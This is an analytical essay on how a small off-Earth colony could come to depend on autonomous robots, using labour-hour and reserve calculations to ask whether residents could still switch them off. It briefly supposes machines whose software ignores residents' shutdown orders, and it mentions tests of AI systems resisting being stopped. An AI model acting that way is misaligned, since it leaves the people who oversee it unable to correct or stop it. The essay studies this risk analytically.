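# Economic dependence of a small colony on autonomous robots, and the risk of its being run by its machines

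## What does it mean for a colony to be run by its machines?

A colony on the Moon or Mars would have to produce its own air, clean water, heat, food and replacements for worn-out parts, which people on Earth get from nature or buy from others. A few hundred residents may not have enough working hours for all of that, and an obvious solution is to leave most of the work to robots. The residents could then become so dependent on the robots that they can't switch them off. Whoever directs the robots, or possibly the robots' own software, would in practice control the colony. Nobody has built such a colony, so any answer has to rely on calculation, theory and comparison with life on Earth.

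A colony, or settlement, here means a community of tens to a few thousand permanent residents who cannot quickly leave or get fresh supplies. Its isolation matters more than its size. A village of 200 people on Earth also depends on machines it doesn't control, such as the power grid and the waterworks. But if the village pumps fail, a tanker can bring water, and in the worst case the residents can leave.

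Autonomous robots are machines, together with the software that directs them, that choose and carry out their own steps without a person guiding each one. A digger that is told to keep the ice hopper full and works out the rest is autonomous, unlike a rover that a driver steers from Earth. The operator is the person, company or government, in the colony or on another planet, that can give the robots orders, update them or withhold their service.

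Work is essential if residents would die or have to leave without it. This means supplying air, water, power, heat and food, and repairing the equipment that supplies them. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026), a feasibility analysis from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes a separate account of equipment, in which newly commissioned machines must keep pace with those that go out of service each year. It has a separate account for each kind of equipment, because extra steel can't make up for a lack of sensors.

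Shutdown means that the residents choose to stop some or all of the autonomous systems. It does not include turning off the air plant, because that would eventually kill the occupants of any habitat off Earth, with or without robots, and so doesn't show who holds power in the colony. The test is whether people could run and repair the plant themselves after the robots and their software had stopped.

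A colony can survive a shutdown if its residents can restore every essential service before its reserve (the stored supply, measured in days of use) runs out, and then keep the service running. Turyshev's condition for outages is that detecting a fault, isolating it and restoring the service must take less time than the first critical stock lasts. He is writing about breakdowns, but the same condition applies when residents shut the machines down on purpose. Only the stocks that the particular failure drains count, because a full water tank doesn't help with a loss of pressure. A pressure leak leaves residents minutes to respond and a gas processing failure leaves hours to days, while replacing a crop takes months. So a colony might be able to switch off its greenhouse robots safely but not the ones that maintain its air.

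### Three conditions behind one phrase

The phrase "run by its machines" could describe any of three conditions. They differ in what would happen if the residents of a hypothetical settlement, with 200 people and 100 robots, voted to stop the robots.

Under *chosen reliance*, everyone would survive if the robots stopped, but life would be harder because people would have to go back to long shifts in the greenhouse and the pump room. They could do this at any time but prefer not to. It is hard to say that the robots rule them, except in the loose sense in which people say that their phones rule them.

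*Lock-in* is a state in which people keep an arrangement they would no longer choose because leaving it would be too expensive or harmful. Here the robots would also stop, but the air or water would run out before anybody could take over, or the colony would survive only with ruinous losses. The vote would probably never take place, because everyone at the meeting would know how it would end. The robots in this case may obey their operator perfectly.

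Under *loss of control*, the residents give the order and the machines' behaviour doesn't change, or changes only on the surface. Neither the residents nor an operator controls the software's decisions.

The phrase "run by its machines" is most misleading when applied to lock-in. If the residents' own council controls the robots, lock-in mainly makes the colony fragile, because it depends on equipment that might fail. If a company on Earth operates them, it can set prices and rules with an implied threat to withdraw the service, so people are ruling the colony through the machines. A separate risk is that the software itself ends up making the decisions and nobody can overrule it. A story about robots taking over fits only this last risk, and a colony that guarded only against it could still end up dependent on a company whose terms it can't refuse.

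A colony can face either risk without the other. A locked-in colony may have robots that work perfectly and obey orders. Another colony's robots might ignore orders, but if the residents can live without them, they can cut the power and do the work themselves. The two risks are worse together because lock-in removes the simplest remedy for faulty software, which is to shut the robots off.

### How near such a colony is

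SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has the most ambitious public plans. In February 2026, Musk wrote that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building "a self-growing city on the moon", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Shifts Focus to Moon as Mars Mission Remains Years Away* (2026). He thought this could be done in less than ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. That month he also gave an industrial reason, quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon*. He saw a way to launch perhaps a terawatt of computing satellites a year from Earth, but said that launching more would require factories on the Moon.

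SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), one of the documents for its stock market listing, presents the plan more soberly. It lists factories for AI satellites, a lunar base that would test whether people can live off local resources, and a "lunar mass driver", an electromagnetic launcher that throws cargo off the surface without a rocket. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk repeated all this to investors on 4 August. He said that SpaceX would build the factories on the Moon and that robots would "be helpful with that". He gave no details of the robot workforce, but Wall presumes that he means Optimus, the humanoid robot of Musk's car company Tesla.

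The order of arrival is the part of the plan that bears on a colony, since a factory with no people in it can't make anyone dependent. *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (RTTNews, 2026) reports Musk as saying that autonomous robots would go first and build the core infrastructure before any astronaut lands. The jobs he named for Optimus include building habitats, installing power systems, extracting water and producing oxygen. Air, water and power make up half the list of essential work. If things went that way, the first residents would move into a place that robots had built and were already running, and they would never have done the work by hand.

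The operator in that case would presumably be SpaceX or a sister company. In its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), SpaceX stated that Musk held 84.3% of its votes and expected him to keep about 83.6% after the offering. The human operator in the lock-in case could therefore come close to being one man, though these figures don't determine how a future colony would govern itself.

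Musk's dates call for caution because he has a financial interest in the vision. Fortune (2026) reported that part of his share award depends on a Martian colony. The company's filing is much gloomier. The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) quotes its warning that lunar and interplanetary industry rests on unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one calls for caution too. Outside engineers' views fall somewhere in between. Jaret Matthews, who left SpaceX to found the rover company Astrolab, expects any lunar factory to be fully robotic because human labour there would be too expensive and dangerous (Gerut, *‘Pure insanity’*, 2026). Ryan Westerdahl, another former SpaceX engineer, says that Musk is "usually off by a few years".

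The plans all depend on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which is far from able to carry them out. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage returning from orbit for the first time, though it lost the booster (The Vanguard USA, *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15*, 2026). This was the fifteenth flight since 2023 and only the second to reach orbit, according to Mediafax's *Imagini incredibile. O navă uriașă a revenit pe Pământ* (2026). SpaceX had still not transferred propellant between ships in orbit, which Starship needs to reach the Moon because it burns nearly all its fuel getting into Earth orbit. RTTNews reported that Musk promised in July to start shipping construction materials to the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026, but by mid-November that looked unachievable.

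SpaceX is targeting the end of 2027 for the first Starship landing on the Moon, according to *SpaceX готовит высадку на Луну уже в 2027 году* (2026). A crew could follow in 2028, according to KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026), and would be the first people to land there since 1972.

Clubic's *Et maintenant, SpaceX veut construire des usines sur la Lune* notes that at the start of 2026 no Optimus robot was yet doing productive work, even in Tesla's own factories, though that may have changed since. Infobae explains that a seller of Tesla accessories made the widely shared video of Optimus robots assembling a lunar base, and that the video does not show a real mission.

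NASA's plans are more modest and better funded in the near term. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Moon Base that starts with robotic scouting of the south pole. NASA plans to add power, cargo and communications between 2029 and 2032, and to make the outpost livable after that. In November 2026 it picked eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion of deliveries. NASA also wants rovers on the surface before crews arrive, but it intends to drive its lunar terrain vehicles remotely from Earth, up to six kilometres a day. Under the definition above, those vehicles are not autonomous robots, and visiting astronauts are not permanent residents.

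The International Space Station is the closest thing to a space settlement that exists, and by November 2025 crews had occupied it continuously for 25 years. But it differs from the colony in question in almost every important way. Astronauts live there for months and then go home. Cargo ships bring food and spare parts from Earth, and engineers on the ground help with every serious repair. In an emergency, the crew can return to Earth within hours in a docked capsule. The station shows that people can keep a habitat running for decades with that support, but not what would happen without it.

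Mars would be the opposite extreme. One of the investors in Gerut's article says that launch opportunities come 26 months apart and the trip takes six months. The Moon is harder to place, because the flight takes only days but a fuelled ship has to be ready. A member of NASA's safety panel estimated that one crewed landing would require around 22 Starship flights, and Musk answered that it would be 6 to 8. In Teslarati's *The Starship moon landing number NASA and Elon Musk can’t agree on*, the journalist Eric Berger estimates that at the higher figure, filling the orbital depot would take about three months even with two launches a week. A lunar colony that kept enough fuelled ships on its own pad to carry everyone home would hardly count as isolated. If it had to wait for a rescue flight from Earth, its reserves might last weeks longer than needed or run out weeks too soon, depending on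 which estimate is right.

Robots on the Moon and visiting crews are plausible within a few years, but a dependent colony is much further off. Turyshev considers habitats that can recover from failures, along with pilot plants for local resources, credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years if investment continues. He writes that the completion of a population that could carry on without Earth "cannot yet be dated". A colony could come to depend on its robots well before then, while still importing a good deal.

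### An old idea, and what can be known about it

The worry is much older than spaceflight, and two works of fiction set out most of the argument before robots existed. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its modern machines because a scholar persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving faster than people and would become their masters. The scholar also argues that humanity would be extinct in six weeks if it lost every tool and the knowledge to make new ones. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live in underground cells and depend on a single vast Machine for air, food and company. No one understands the whole Machine, and when the apparatus that repairs it breaks down, the Machine stops and its inhabitants die. Butler's scholar mostly fears loss of control, while Forster's story is closer to lock-in and includes the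 repair problem. Neither book is evidence that these things would happen.

No such colony exists yet, so the evidence has to come from other sources, which vary in quality. Engineering models are the most precise, but their results depend on uncertain inputs. They can show that a given crew with given stores has eleven days to make a repair that takes fourteen, which is about as close to proof as this subject allows. In one of Turyshev's cases, a settlement of 1,000 residents that makes its own replacement equipment needs an average of 19.5 megawatts of electricity instead of 11.8. The higher figure ranges from 17 to 26 depending on how long the equipment is assumed to last. We don't know which end of that range is more realistic because nobody has run a water plant in lunar dust for ten years.

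Economic and political theory deals with how people would use their position, such as whether a sole supplier of air would exploit its monopoly or what residents could offer in return. An argument of this kind can be valid without showing how often the predicted behavior occurs. Its conclusion also depends on what one assumes the operator wants, and a company that hopes to attract more settlers has reasons to behave well.

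Historical comparisons with company towns, or with remote settlements that depended on supply ships, at least involve real people under real pressure. But nobody controlled those people's air, and the companies and governors who held power over them needed human workers and soldiers, who sometimes went on strike or refused orders. An operator with obedient robots might not face that check, so the comparisons could understate the danger. They could also overstate it, since historians write more about the towns that went wrong than about the ones the company ran decently.

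Studies of automation and AI on Earth measure how well people take over when an automatic system fails, or what AI systems do in tests when someone tries to stop them. These are the only direct observations of the human and machine sides of the problem. But unlike colonists, the people studied can go home at the end of the day, and the AI systems that researchers can test in 2026 are not those that would run a colony decades from now.

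## Why would a small colony give most of its work to robots?

A small colony would give most of its work to robots mainly because its settlers would have too few working hours to do it all themselves. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) calculates how many people an isolated colony on Mars would need to do all its own work. The calculation uses an engineering model built on estimates, and Salotti calls the result rough.

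### Hours needed and hours available

The model compares the time that survival work requires over one Martian year, which lasts 16,487 hours, with the time that the settlers have for it. The colony is viable if the available time exceeds the required time.

Salotti calculates the available time by subtracting ten hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing. He then subtracts a quarter of the population, because small children do no work and old people do less. He calculates the required work by listing 31 activities, from agriculture and metal production to childcare and medicine, and estimating how long each would take somebody who lived entirely alone. Managing the air would take 380 hours a year and producing metal 5,640. His estimates add up to about 58,700 hours, more than three times the number in a year, so nobody could live there alone on their own work.

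People who live together can share the work, and the model represents this with a *sharing factor*. If a job takes a lone settler r hours a year, it takes each of n settlers r/nᵃ hours, where the exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and differs from job to job. One oxygen plant can serve everybody under the same dome, so Salotti guesses that each person in a group of 100 would spend a twenty-fifth of the lone settler's time on it, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.7. Farming has an exponent of only 0.3, because twice as many people eat twice as much. Each settler in the same group would still spend a quarter of the lone settler's hours on farming.

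As the group grows, the work required of each person takes less time, while the time each person has stays the same. Salotti reports that the two are equal at 110 settlers. At that size, about half of the required work is social, such as raising children and providing health care.

His printed figures don't reproduce this result. At 110 people, the activities in his tables add up to about 6,780 hours per settler, but he gives the available time as 5,152. He seems to have made a mistake in calculating the available time, multiplying three quarters of the population by 41.7%, the share of the day that people spend sleeping, eating and washing, instead of by the remaining 58.3%. Correcting this would lower the minimum to about 93 people, while using his printed available time would raise it to about 250. The inputs are also very uncertain (he gives metal production as 5,640 hours plus or minus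 3,800), so I would treat 110 as an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

Salotti's assumptions matter at least as much as his arithmetic. His settlers live very simply, growing food in sunlit glass greenhouses and cleaning their water with natural filters. They may accept losing three to five years of life to radiation in exchange for windows. Salotti also assumes they can do everything without computers or robots. He leaves open whether such tools, which last only about ten years, would save more time than people would spend making and maintaining them. This is a serious objection to robots in a colony that has to build its own. A colony that imports them avoids the problem as long as spare parts keep arriving.

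Even on these terms, every productive settler in the corrected version is busy for 14 hours a day, all year, although that includes cooking, looking after children and some sport. The workload could be heavier on the Moon, because nights there last about 14 days and crops might need artificial light.

A colony short of working hours could import more finished goods. *Parametric equation for the settlement of mars* (Salotti, 2019) converts the missing hours into a mass of cargo that must come from Earth each year. More settlers would add hours, but each would need food, air and medical care. Robots are attractive because they add hours without adding people to support.

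### Too few specialists

An hour of a dentist's time can't replace an hour of a welder's. By Salotti's figures, the chemical industry in a colony of 110 settlers would take about 5% of all the work, or the full time of roughly four people. Those four would have to know how to make every chemical product the colony relied on, and the colony could lose a quarter of the department if one of them had an accident.

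*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* gives a much lower minimum initial population of 22. This 2023 simulation includes accidents, stress and settlers of four personality types. But it counts a colony as stable if its population stays above ten for 28 years, which doesn't measure whether its members could make a replacement pump. In Live Science's *Just 22 people are needed to colonize Mars*, Salotti stood by his 110 and argued that a self-reliant colony needs a wider range of knowledge and skills.

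The International Space Station shows on a small scale how being a generalist slows people down. Shuttle astronauts used to practise the exact spacewalk they would perform, while station crews train in general skills because nobody knows in advance what will break. Alpert and Mularski, in *An Alternative Approach to Human Servicing of Crewed Earth Orbiting Spacecraft*, report an estimate that station crews take 25% longer over a given task. Colonists would face the same difficulty for decades, with many more things that could break.

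### Work in a pressure suit

Many of the jobs would be outdoors, where people work slowly and at some risk. *Extravehicular Activities* (Gernhardt, Dervay and colleagues, 2013) reports that NASA's suit holds about the same pressure as an inflated basketball. This makes the suit stiff, so every movement takes effort, and astronauts injure their shoulders, wrists and fingernails. Before going out, they also have to breathe pure oxygen to clear their bodies of nitrogen, which could cause decompression sickness when the pressure drops. One shuttle procedure required four hours of this, and researchers later developed a two-hour version with exercise.

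Alpert and Mularski estimate that one spacewalk takes more than 120 hours of crew time to prepare, for about seven hours outside. If two people go out, each hour of outdoor work takes eight or nine hours of preparation. A colony would have to do far better, and it probably could. NASA (2024) plans for 24 hours of suited work a week on exploration missions, compared with about eight hours every two months on the space station. Living at low pressure, as Salotti's settlers do under their dome, would remove most of the time spent breathing oxygen before going out. But even NASA's planned pace is only three eight-hour days a week.

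The loads are also far too large for people to move with shovels. Turyshev calculates that shielding one hectare of Martian habitat against cosmic rays would take about 63,000 tonnes of local material. *Mars Seed* (2026) describes a habitat that makes its products with microbes and needs about four tonnes of regolith (the loose rock and dust on the surface) every day, mostly for shielding. The design uses autonomous robots for the hauling from the start.

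### A robotic industry on paper

The best-known attempt to calculate what robots could do in place of people is *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016). It describes an industry on the Moon that starts small, builds most of its own machinery and needs no residents. Metzger and colleagues cite the physicist Gerard O'Neill's view that an orbiting colony would need more than 10,000 people to pay for itself, and they think robots remove that requirement. Robots also deal with the shortage of specialists, since a skill that one robot has learned can be copied to all the others as a file.

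The first shipment in their plan weighs about 7.7 tonnes and consists of five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, a power station and three humanoid "robonauts" that assemble and maintain the rest. This set can't copy itself, so it uses poor lunar alloys to build a cruder second generation whose machines each weigh 2.5 times as much as the originals. Later generations improve on that one until the sixth makes everything on the Moon, including computer chips. Earth supplies most of the electronics in the early stages.

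If the machines build at half their top speed, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years become 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots. At full speed, with 41 tonnes landed, the model produces up to 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The results are so far apart because small changes compound from one generation to the next, which is also a reason to distrust both. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough and say its details matter less than the general picture.

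The plan is sensitive to the assumed speed of its printers. It has each one making 0.5 kilograms of parts an hour, while commercial machines at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. As a faster method, the paper proposes printing moulds and casting the parts in metal, which it estimates would produce a kilogram an hour.

In October 2026 Turyshev recalculated the output of the first equipment set. On the original assumptions it makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. He then tried less favourable values, two of which came from the original paper:

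| Assumption changed | Accepted parts (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.5 |
| Each printer makes 0.1 kg an hour instead of 0.5 | 4.91 |
| Solar power is available 40% of the time instead of 70% | 14.0 |
| One part in five fails inspection | 19.6 |
| All three together | 2.24 |

With all three changes, the electricity needed for each kilogram of accepted parts rises from 16 to 101 kilowatt-hours.

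A tenfold fall in output matters because the machines wear out while they are building their replacements. A second-generation set would weigh about 19 tonnes. The first set could make that much in nine or ten months on the original figures, but would need more than eight years on the unfavourable ones. If robots and vehicles last about ten years, as Salotti assumes, much of the first set would be near the end of its life when its replacement was ready.

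Turyshev tested only this first step, not the six-generation forecast, and his low figure isn't a prediction. Faster printers or casting would recover much of the loss. Still, a colony would be unwise to count on robots that multiply by themselves. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, says his own model may prove "far too simplistic" if hardware fails and there are no humans to repair it. He would rather build the industry next to a crewed outpost. In the early years, then, the colonists and the robots would depend on each other.

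### What robots can do unattended in 2026

Existing robots are much less capable than the ones in the plan. Turyshev reviews what robots have done in space. Dextre, a robot on the outside of the space station, exchanges batteries and electrical units of about 100 kilograms, but people on the ground operate it. Mission Extension Vehicles, which are commercial spacecraft, dock with ageing satellites and push them with their own engines, but don't repair or refuel them. A related craft with a robotic payload was launched in July 2026, though a successful launch is little evidence that it can repair a satellite.

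Robotic construction has reached a similar stage. In NASA's ARMADAS experiments on Earth, three robots assembled a metre-scale structure from identical units in about 100 hours of operation, spread over several weeks. Experiments on the space station have shown that software trained by machine learning can control a free-flying robot. But none of the demonstrations Turyshev cites shows a robot fleet maintaining itself, and he considers it unproven that robots can completely dismantle and rebuild equipment without human help.

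Digging looks more promising. A test on Earth suggests that one prototype excavator could deliver about 172 kilograms an hour, assuming a ten-metre haul. At that rate, one machine running almost around the clock could supply *Mars Seed*. Shielding Turyshev's hectare in two years would take about 40 of them, each working half the time. Nobody has run one in the field for that long, so it isn't known whether they would survive two years of abrasive dust.

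Metzger describes a plant of the Japanese company Fanuc where robots built about 50 other robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. He explains that simple robots are enough there because the work is highly structured. A colony greenhouse designed for robots could be nearly as orderly, with every tray in a known position, but repairing a burst pipe behind a panel is less predictable. The Fanuc example is old, and robots on Earth may now handle disorder much better, but that ability would still have to carry over to vacuum, dust and low gravity.

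On this evidence, a colony founded today could leave hauling, monitoring and swapping purpose-built modules to robots, with people close at hand, but it would need people to repair its air plant. The robots in the example colony below are therefore assumed to be better than any that have worked in space so far.

### From remote control to autonomy

People can make up for a robot's poor judgement by controlling it remotely, and the lunar plan of Metzger and colleagues begins that way. An operator on Earth would work in a simulated copy of the site, and the robot on the Moon would repeat the operator's movements after a delay. Metzger and colleagues think this could work even for screwing parts together.

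The delay limits remote control, though, because a robot pressing a connector into place has to correct its movements constantly, and a late correction can make the error worse. Turyshev allows the delay to take up at most an eighth of each cycle of movement, so a remote operator can steady only movements whose cycle lasts at least eight times as long as the signal's round trip. The round trip to the Moon takes 2.56 seconds, so the cycle must last at least 20 seconds or so. NASA gives an average round trip of 20 minutes for Mars, which would require a cycle of at least 2 hours and 40 minutes. The robot must therefore limit its force, avoid collisions and back away from trouble by itself, but somebody far away can still choose its goals and approve risky steps.

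Operators inside the colony would have no such delay, but driving the robots would use up the hours the robots were supposed to save. Metzger likewise argues that without enough autonomy, the cost of human labour limits how far the industry can grow. He expects one person to supervise more and more robots until the supervision becomes loose.

How many robots one person can supervise depends on how often the robots need help and for how long. Turyshev calculates the daily operator time by multiplying the number of robots by the daily interventions each one needs and the length of each intervention. If 100 robots each need one 30-minute intervention a day, the total is 50 operator-hours. It falls to 8.3 if each intervention takes five minutes. These averages include no margin for several robots needing help at once.

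*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots that would service computers in orbit. In its high case, each megawatt of equipment needs 500 maintenance operations a year, and robots fail to complete one in a hundred even after a retry and help from another robot. Each failure requires 20 hours of human work, so the five failures a year add 100 hours to the 40 hours of planned work. If the robots failed only once in a thousand operations, the unplanned work would fall to ten hours. Making the robots faster at routine jobs would save the crew very little time by comparison.

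A colony has a strong reason to prefer robots that ask for help less often. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026), a paper on field tests of robot teams for the Moon, treats human time as a scarce resource and records the share of a mission that people spend operating the robots. A colony that tried only to reduce that share would gain working hours, but its residents would spend less and less time dealing with the machines' work.

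### The example colony

An invented colony makes the effect of these numbers easier to see. All its figures are illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic:

| Example colony (illustration) | |
|---|---|
| Residents | 200 |
| Residents who work | 120 |
| Hours per worker | 2,000 a year |
| All human working hours | 240,000 a year |
| Essential work | 600,000 hours a year |
| Done by 100 autonomous robots | 480,000 hours (80%) |
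| Done by people | 120,000 hours (20%) |

An hour of robot work here means the amount of work one person would do in an hour. Each robot does 4,800 such hours a year, or about 13 a day, which leaves time for charging and repairs.

Residents spend half of their working time on essential work, which leaves 120,000 hours a year for teaching, medicine, administration, any goods for trade, and supervising the robots. If each robot needs one half-hour intervention a day, supervision takes 18,250 hours a year, the full time of about nine workers. If the intervention lasts five minutes, supervision takes about 3,000 hours, or one and a half workers. Driving every robot by hand would take 480,000 hours, twice what the whole workforce can supply. The colony can therefore use robots on this scale only if they are autonomous or if about 240 full-time operators on Earth drive them.

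Without the robots, each of the 120 workers would have to work 5,000 hours a year, nearly 14 hours a day with no days off. If they kept their normal hours and closed the school and the clinic, they could cover 40% of the essential work, provided they still knew how to do it. How long they could continue would depend on the colony's reserves.

The assumed working year is a little generous. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* estimates that each member of an orbital crew would have about 1,500 to 1,700 productive technical hours a year, after exercise, training, emergency drills and housekeeping. The figure of 600,000 hours of essential work is harder to defend. For 200 people, Salotti's tables imply only about 280,000 hours per Earth year for food, air, water, energy, industry and building. The 120 workers could manage that without robots if each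 worked about 2,300 hours a year, but they would have little time for anything else.

But the tables describe people who live without computers, electric grow lights or artificial water filters. The example colony has more equipment and therefore more repairs, including repairs to the robots. Doubling the hours is a guess at the extra work, and a colony with less equipment could keep the robots' share well below 80%.

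## When does switching the machines off become impossible?

Robots do 80% of the essential work in the example colony, but that percentage doesn't show whether the residents could live without them. A colony with large stores and residents with practical skills might manage without robots that did 95% of its work, while another might not survive losing the one machine that keeps its air clean. It also depends on what the residents switch off.

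### Three kinds of shutdown

The colony's automation has three layers. Simple controllers inside the equipment keep a pump at its set speed or open a breaker when the voltage rises too far. Robots haul, harvest and repair. Decision software plans and assigns the robots' work and adjusts the equipment's settings. The residents could stop the decision software, stop the robot fleet, or cut the power to the computers that run both.

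If the residents stop the decision software, the pumps and fans keep running at their last settings, and each robot finishes its job and waits. But nobody schedules the next filter change or notices that a crop is ripening early. The residents can do this planning themselves and give the robots one job at a time, which makes sense if they distrust the decision software but still trust the robots to carry out an order. If they also distrust the software inside each robot, they would have to drive the robots by hand, which would take twice the working hours they have.

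Stopping the fleet ends the hauling, harvesting and repairs. The air plant keeps running until a hopper runs empty or a part breaks, which might happen after an hour or a month. The residents can still use the decision software for advice, such as which valve has failed and where the spare is.

Cutting power to the computers stops the robots, the decision software and everything else those computers run. In a badly designed colony, this could include the air plant's controllers, the gas sensors and the alarms. Turyshev counts power, cooling and software among the things that different services share. He points out that running a processor on outside power doesn't show that it would work with the habitat's own generator down.

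| What the residents stop | What ends at once | What carries on for a time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision software | Planning, scheduling, automatic diagnosis of faults | The plant, and robots working on single orders |
| Robot fleet | Hauling, harvesting, repairs | The plant, its sensors, and advice from the software |
| Power to the computers | All of the above, plus any controls, alarms and radios on the same computers | Only equipment with separate controls |

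The calculations below assume that the residents stop both the robots and the decision software, while the simple controllers inside the plant keep working.

### The stock test

The stock test is Turyshev's condition that a lost service must be back before the first critical stock runs out. For each stock, he takes the amount in store (S), subtracts the minimum that has to remain (S_min) and divides by the amount the colony draws each day (D). This gives the number of days the stock will last:

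T = (S − S_min) / D

In a deliberate shutdown, the residents know at once what has stopped, so they spend nearly all the restoration time getting the services running by hand.

The example colony's reserves and restoration times are invented, like its other figures. The last column converts the reserves into mass at the daily rates Turyshev uses, which are 0.84 kg of oxygen, 4 kg of water and 0.62 kg of dry food per person.

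| Example colony (illustration) | Reserve | Restoration by hand | Margin | Mass of the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 10 days | 3 days | 7 days | 1.7 tonnes of oxygen |
| Water | 60 days | 20 days | 40 days | 48 tonnes |
| Food | 120 days | 150 days | −30 days | 15 tonnes, dry |

The masses don't include everything the reserves require. A ten-day air reserve needs a way to remove carbon dioxide, which builds up however much oxygen is in the tanks. A water reserve also needs empty tanks, because people keep producing wastewater while the processor is down. For a ten-day interruption in a settlement of 1,000, Turyshev sets aside 40 tonnes of clean water and room for 40 tonnes of wastewater.

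The colony fails the test on food, even though food is its longest reserve. People would have to convert the greenhouse to hand work, replant it and wait for the crop to ripen, and the stored food would run out a month before the harvest. The air reserve lasts only ten days, but people can restart the air plant in three days.

The residents would have some ways around this. If everybody ate 80% of a normal ration from the first day, the food would last exactly 150 days, though they would be hungry while doing much more physical work than usual. They could wait for a good harvest and fill the stores before stopping the robots, but they might not want to wait if they suspected a dangerous fault. Or they could stop only the robots that serve the air and water plants and leave the greenhouse robots running. That wouldn't help if the reason for the shutdown was software that all the robots ran.

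Reserves give residents time to make a repair, but they can't make up a lasting shortfall. Suppose the residents got the greenhouse working by hand with 120 days of food still in store, but could grow only 90% of what they ate. They would use a tenth of a day's food from the store each day and empty it after 1,200 days. Doubling the store would delay this by another 1,200 days. To survive a shutdown, people must therefore be able to keep a service going as well as restart it.

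A shortfall can also build up over repeated breakdowns. In one of Turyshev's cases, a wastewater plant is down for ten days in every 35. It has only 25 days to process 35 days of wastewater, so its capacity must be at least 1.4 times the normal inflow (35/25). With less capacity, the plant falls further behind in every cycle, however large the tanks are.

### The hours test

The hours test compares the residents' manual capacity with the essential work they would have to do. In an emergency they could give up new construction, a varied diet and most comforts. This survival level of essential work takes 300,000 hours a year in the example colony, half the normal amount.

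The 120 workers normally work a total of 240,000 hours a year, which is less than the 300,000 needed even if they all leave their other jobs. If each worked emergency shifts of about 58 hours a week without holidays, or 3,000 hours a year, the total would be 360,000. The colony therefore passes, with 60,000 hours to spare.

The margin equals the work of 20 people, which is less than it seems. The colony passes only while nearly every worker is healthy and has the necessary skills, and people who never do a job tend to lose the skill for it. The workers would also need time to restore the stopped services. They would have about 25,000 spare hours over the 150 days before the first harvest, plus the hours those services would normally have needed.

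The colony passes the hours test but fails the stock test, because its residents could run it by hand from the sixth month onwards but their food would run out at the end of the fourth. A colony with five years of food but too few workers would fail the hours test instead. Its residents would be comfortable at first, but the colony would decline as equipment wore out faster than they could repair it.

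### Crossing the line without deciding to

The example colony came to depend on its robots without its residents ever having to vote on it. Suppose its food store has always held 24,000 daily rations. With 150 residents, the store would have lasted 160 days, longer than the 150 days needed to restore food production by hand. When the 160th resident arrived, the store would have lasted only 150 days, and the colony could no longer survive a complete shutdown on full rations. The residents would have noticed only that someone new had arrived.

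A growing colony can avoid this by adding to its reserves as it grows. Turyshev's condition for each material is

(P + I) / N ≥ (1 − c)q + γs

where P is local production, I is imports and N is the number of residents. On the right, q is the amount each person uses, c is the share of it that the colony recovers, γ is the growth rate and s is the reserve per person. The term γs is the cost of providing newcomers with reserves of their own. If the example colony grew by 5% a year, it would need to set aside six extra rations per resident each year to keep its 120 days of food. That is only 1.6% more than people eat, and nobody would notice if the colony skipped it. But after five years without additions, the store would last 94 days.

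Population growth also affects the hours test, especially if the new residents are children. Survival work takes 1,500 hours a year per resident. If that rate holds and the number of workers stays at 120, emergency shifts can no longer cover the work once there are more than 240 residents. The real limit would be somewhat higher, because some jobs take little more time for 240 people than for 200.

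Running down stores has the same effect as growth. Suppose the colony's water plant had the ten-day breakdowns from Turyshev's case but could produce only 1.2 times normal demand. In each 35-day cycle, the residents would draw ten days of water from the reserve and the plant would put back five. After eight cycles, or about nine months, the 60-day reserve would be down to 20 days, which is how long it takes to restore the supply by hand. The residents would never have gone without water during that time, and no single breakdown would have lasted more than ten days.

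Switching the machines off can also become impossible while the stores are full, because new equipment may lengthen the restoration time. The colony might replace its greenhouse shelves with denser racks that robots tend through gaps too narrow for a person. Harvests would improve, but people would have to rebuild the racks before they could grow anything by hand. The colony might also buy a better water processor that only the decision software can calibrate. If the new processor raised the restoration time from 20 days to 70, water would fail the stock test even if every tank were full.

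Each of these choices is reasonable by itself, and none makes the colony work worse on an ordinary day. Residents would have to do the calculation or try a shutdown to find out that they could no longer switch the machines off, so any useful indicator of dependence has to draw on both tests.

### Biosphere 2

Eight people experienced a slow loss of air in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass building in the Arizona desert. They went in on 26 September 1991 and stayed for two years, growing their own food and recycling their air, water and waste. The building covered 1.27 hectares and contained a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. It exchanged less than 10% of its air with the outside per year.

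Oxygen began to fall soon after the doors closed. *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* (Dempster, 2008) reports that it dropped from 20.9% of the air to about 14.4% in 475 days, an average of roughly 140 parts per million a day. Microbes in the soil used oxygen faster than the plants produced it. The plants would normally have turned the resulting carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of the carbon dioxide and locked its oxygen away in calcium carbonate.

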